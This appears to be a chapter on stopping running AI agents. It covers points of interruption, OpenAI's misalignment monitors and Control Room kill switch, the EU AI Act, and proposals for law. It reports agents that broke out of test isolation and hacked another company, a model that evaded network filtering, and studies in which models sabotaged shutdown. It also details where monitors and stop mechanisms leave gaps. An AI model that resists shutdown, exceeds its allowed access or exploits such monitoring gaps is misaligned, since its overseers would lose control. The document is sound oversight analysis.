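An owner who can't reach the agent may still be able to reach someone who can stop it. For the mailbox agent, that could be a neighbour with a key to the house, the mail company or the model provider. Each controls a different part of the system, and stopping one part can leave the others running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats this division of control as one of the main reasons existing law fits agents badly.

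### Where an agent can be interrupted

Perez, a law professor, points out that the program acting on a model's output is ordinary software, so someone can stop it by closing an account or cutting a connection, regardless of what the model writes.

In practice the "program" is several programs, often run by different companies. The table lists the main places where somebody could interrupt an agent.

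| Place | Who controls it | What a stop there ends | What can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model servers | The model provider | New replies from the model | The harness, and tools and scripts already running |
| Harness | The owner, or the vendor of a cloud agent | New tool calls and model requests | Tools already running |
| Host computer | Anyone who can get to it, or the cloud company that rents it out | Every process on that machine | Jobs handed to other machines |
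| Tool connector | Whoever runs the connector | New calls through it | The agent's loop and its other tools |
| Outside account | The service, or an administrator such as an employer | New changes to that account | The agent's work everywhere else |
| Network link | The household, employer or internet company | Traffic over that link | Local commands |
| Data-centre hardware | The operator of the data centre | Everything running on that hardware | Programs on all other machines |

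Stopping the model's servers sounds like the most complete of these, but it can miss the work that does the damage:

1. The model replies with a call to run a script that deletes 500 messages.
2. The harness on the home computer starts the script.
3. The provider blocks the owner's account, and the harness's next request to the model fails.
4. The script needs nothing more from the model, so it deletes all 500 messages.

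If the owner had set up the harness to switch to another company's model when the first one failed, the loop would continue too.

The mail company could have blocked the deletions directly. Someone who needs help quickly should therefore start with whoever controls the affected account, such as the mail account for a mailbox or the cloud account for a runaway cloud bill.

Some of the agent's effects cannot be undone, wherever it is stopped. A recipient may already have read the e-mail, a stranger may have copied a file the agent published, and a letter deleted without a backup is gone. Borrowing from climate policy, Perez distinguishes measures that reduce the risk that nobody can stop a system from adaptation, which prepares for a stop that fails or comes too late. For the mailbox owner, adaptation would mean keeping a backup, warning people who received a wrong message and changing any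 password the agent sent out.

Anyone else who is allowed to stop the agent also needs a way to prove it. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. A helper should therefore have a key that, like the owner's backup key, can only stop runs. The agent should not decide whose request to accept.

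Someone also has to see stopping the agent as their job. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station, where a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. A company that gives twenty employees the power to stop an agent should probably still assign the job to one who is on duty.

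### Hundreds of agents and two companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

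Hugging Face could see the intrusion and shut the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't stop them because OpenAI controlled the machines running them, and OpenAI had not linked the attack to its own test. For now, a company under attack by an agent can protect only its own systems. It would be in a better position if the agent's requests identified an operator that had somebody on call.

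Stopping one of 700 agents achieves little if the others can carry on its work, so whoever runs them needs a single command that stops the whole group. They also need a record of which agents are in the group, which is harder to keep when agents that should be isolated have started working together.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behavior on the evaluation where the incident began. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time for a person to intervene. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, with monitors it had expanded after the incident, and nobody has published an independent check. The replay shows that the monitors can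 recognize this attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a future attack.

### An alert that nobody clears

A month after the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out what staff should do when they are unsure whether an agent is misbehaving. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

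The rule is a kind of fail-closed pause in which the reason to pause is an unanswered question rather than an expired lease. It puts the burden on the people who want the run to continue, which seems right when an agent may be breaking into something. But "expected to" means the rule relies on staff, who could miss the page or disagree about what the evidence shows. A timer that paused the run automatically would be stricter.

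The same post gives a second 30-minute figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. The time to investigate starts only when the teams receive the alert.

In September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network filtering and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Yet the teams took two and a half hours to cut off the run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*.

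That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rule. The alert may have had a lower priority than the rule covers, or the teams may have decided quickly and then struggled to shut the run down. Clubic does not report which happened, and a faster stop mechanism would help only in the second case. After the incident, OpenAI paused this kind of training for its most advanced models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

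A monitor has to check what the agent is doing before anyone can receive an alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. First, small classifiers check for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can go through the full history before the system alerts a person.

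For its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex, OpenAI skips the classifiers and uses the second model directly. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, that model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the agent could do a lot between checks. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

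Few other operators could spare the computing power to monitor their agents this closely. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system for carrying out a stop once somebody has decided on one. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks all the work its research teams do with models, including training and evaluation runs. The company says the service halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

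1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue.
4. If somebody orders a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

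The order to stop the agent can come from an engineer or the automatic monitoring. Clubic reports that in serious cases OpenAI lets the monitoring model stop a job without waiting for a person.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write their own code for each job and change it often, while the engines are far fewer and handle requests in much the same way. Khan's gate for effects also sits at a point that every request has to pass, but it blocks the next e-mail or deletion, whereas Control Room blocks the model's next reply.

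Agents running under one identifier would all lose access to their models at once. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a termination applies to every model and engine the job uses. If the agents ran as separate jobs, someone would have to find every identifier before stopping them all.

**Cached authorisations.** The 35-second delay comes from a caching layer, which stores recent responses from Control Room so that the engines don't have to check with it on every request. A job can therefore keep using a recent permission for a short time after Control Room withdraws it. As with short leases, a faster stop requires more messages. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

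Control Room keeps authorising a job until somebody orders a stop, whereas the mailbox owner's lease runs out if the phone goes silent. An up-to-date authorisation therefore shows that the service is working, but not that anybody is watching the job.

**What the clock leaves out.** The 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene. The stages before and after it can take much longer.

| Stage | OpenAI's figure |
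|---|---|
| Checking the agent's activity | Moving towards at least every 30 minutes |
| Issuing an alert after the monitoring surfaces a concern | Aim of 30 minutes |
| Ruling out a false alarm before a pause | 30 minutes |
| Ending model output after a decision | At most 35 seconds |
| Ending tools that are already running | None |

If each of the first three stages took its full 30 minutes, the model could keep producing output for about an hour and a half after the first sign of trouble. An agent acting every two seconds would take about 2,700 actions in that time, compared with 17 or 18 in the final 35 seconds. These figures combine targets from different months, so they illustrate proportions and don't predict a particular case. In September, OpenAI's monitors were much faster than this, but the response was slower.

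The last row of the table covers work that no longer needs a model. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running after it loses access to model output. If the last reply before the cut-off started a 30-second command, that command could finish about 65 seconds after the decision. A background script could run for hours unless OpenAI also killed the process or used another hard stop.

If the Control Room service goes down, whether because of a bug or sabotage, the engines reject all requests until it returns. At launch, this rule applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days, according to The Insider. The rule prevents an obvious way of bypassing the system, which is to disable it, but it also means that a fault in one service could halt a large part of the company's research.

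The design also depends on every engine checking with Control Room. Clubic reports that OpenAI continuously runs agents and scripts to search for engines started without the check, whether by mistake or deliberately.

All the performance figures come from OpenAI. Clubic found no published independent verification, and CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. The general design is believable because it uses ordinary software in a place OpenAI controls. The claim that it always works within 35 seconds needs outside testing, particularly when the servers are busy or partly broken.

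None of this helps the owner of the mailbox. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate ways to take down its public models. Taking down a whole model to stop one agent would interrupt every customer's agent. Monitoring designed to find security breaches also might not detect an agent that has permission to delete mail but is deleting the wrong messages, because only the owner knows which messages matter.

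### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop control that works. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as AI used for hiring or credit scoring. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state usefully rules out some abrupt stops, arguably including a halt halfway through the shop's database migration. But Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state, who may order a halt or on what evidence. The supplier must build in the ability to stop the system, and the organisation that uses it must make sure someone oversees it. Under Article 26, the organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks.

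Article 14 doesn't mention an overseer whose interface has failed. A reasonable reading is that a stop button that fails when the network drops doesn't enable anyone to interrupt the system. A supplier would then have to provide a second way to stop the agent, or make it pause when it loses contact. Article 15 gives this reading some support, since it lets suppliers choose how to make high-risk systems robust and includes backup and fail-safe plans among the options.

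No court has had to decide whether that reading is correct, because the duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 probably wouldn't help the mailbox owner. Tidying a personal mailbox isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to people acting privately.

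Members of the US Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez, writing in early October, found that Congress had enacted no federal rules on stopping AI systems, and that no American law specific to AI gave anyone the power to halt a running system. State laws require companies to make reports, assessments or disclosures. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required the capability for a "full shutdown". For now, an American user whose interface fails has to rely on the vendor's design and on ordinary contract and consumer law.

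The US government has nevertheless used other powers to stop AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. Agents that depended on those models would have lost access partway through their work, regardless of what their owners wanted. Anthropic disputed the evidence for the order. Perez uses the episode to argue that a technical ability to stop a system resolves little when nobody has agreed who may use it or why.

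South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but the procedure starts only when a government agency requests it. A user who has lost contact with an agent can't start the procedure.

### What official and professional guidance adds

Guidance can be more specific than law because nobody has to enforce it, but much of it gives little detail about stopping a running agent. In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to have mechanisms for deactivating a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend, and to assign responsibility for using them. The framework doesn't specify what should happen if the responsible person can't reach the system.

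Security specialists tend to focus on prevention. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project publishes a standard list of software risks that includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more permission or autonomy than its task requires. The project recommends granting only the permissions the task needs and requiring approval for actions with serious consequences. Both measures would have limited the damage in the mailbox, but as Perez points out, neither stops a system that is already running.

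Researchers, companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the eighth of which is interruptibility. They also recognized that developers, the organisations using agents, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility for managing these risks. Their agreement is advisory and gives users no right to demand that any of these parties stop an agent.

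Perez surveyed forty laws, official frameworks and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve and when work could resume. He also found that none of the leading AI developers' frameworks provided for stopping a model already in operation. OpenAI's August rule provides for something similar in its own research, but the company published it in a separate post and said it would revise its framework later.

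A review of thirty deployed agents, which Perez cites, found that most of their developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features, so a buyer who wanted to know whether an agent pauses when its interface disconnects would often have to test it.

### Is a single kill switch workable?

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers because it suggests that one device can stop the machine. An agent's work may be spread across a model provider, a home computer and several outside services. No single switch reaches all of these, and the companies that run them have different information and legal powers.

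He also worries that a capable agent could work against its own stop. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made most of them more likely to resist.

Perez acknowledges that experiments like this one are stylised and can't show how common the behavior is. In a benchmark with more realistic and harmless tasks, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, one of the lowest among the kinds of misbehavior measured. The tests are a good reason to put the stop where the model can't change it, but a weaker reason to expect an ordinary mailbox agent to resist being stopped.

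A working stop switch can also do harm. Someone may press it without good cause, or stop thousands of agents in the middle of jobs that can't safely be left unfinished. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June affected far more people than the order had named.

Control Room is a central switch that lets OpenAI stop any job in its research infrastructure without relying on the job's code. It stops only the model's output, and it works because one company owns the engines and can require every request to pass the same check. A government that wanted a similar switch for all agents would need control over many companies' servers, and it still couldn't stop a model running on somebody's home computer.

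Perez's alternative is to require several stops and to plan for some of them to fail. His proposal has three main parts for reducing the risk:

- Whoever controls a place where an agent can be halted would have a duty to keep that stop working.
- Public authorities could order an emergency interruption of the underlying infrastructure.
- Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide on a stop.

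Backup channels, and measures to contain and repair the harm, would cover cases in which the stop fails.

His study of past incidents gives some support to the first part. He had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI incidents, and kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people usually lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases of fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, and the technical ability to intervene in cases involving physical harm or agents. A law that only let officials order a stop would therefore do little about agents until somebody had built the means to carry out the order.

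That conclusion depends on language models judging whether a stop would have been possible, often from brief public accounts. The 80% figure is also probably too high for AI systems in general, because an agent that its owner stops in time seldom becomes a reported incident. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, possibly because people watch those systems more closely or because their failures are easier to see.

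Requiring several stops means more to maintain and more ways for a mistake or an attacker to halt useful work. When several organisations can stop an agent, they also have to agree on when it may restart. If the mail company restored the agent's access while the home computer was still running the old job, the deletions could begin again.

A duty to keep stop mechanisms working would help the mailbox owner only if it included a way to request a stop from outside the failed interface. A mail account's access settings would qualify, as would a shutdown control in a cloud vendor's account settings. Perez's proposal is mainly about regulators and companies, but a legislator who adopted it could add that requirement fairly easily.
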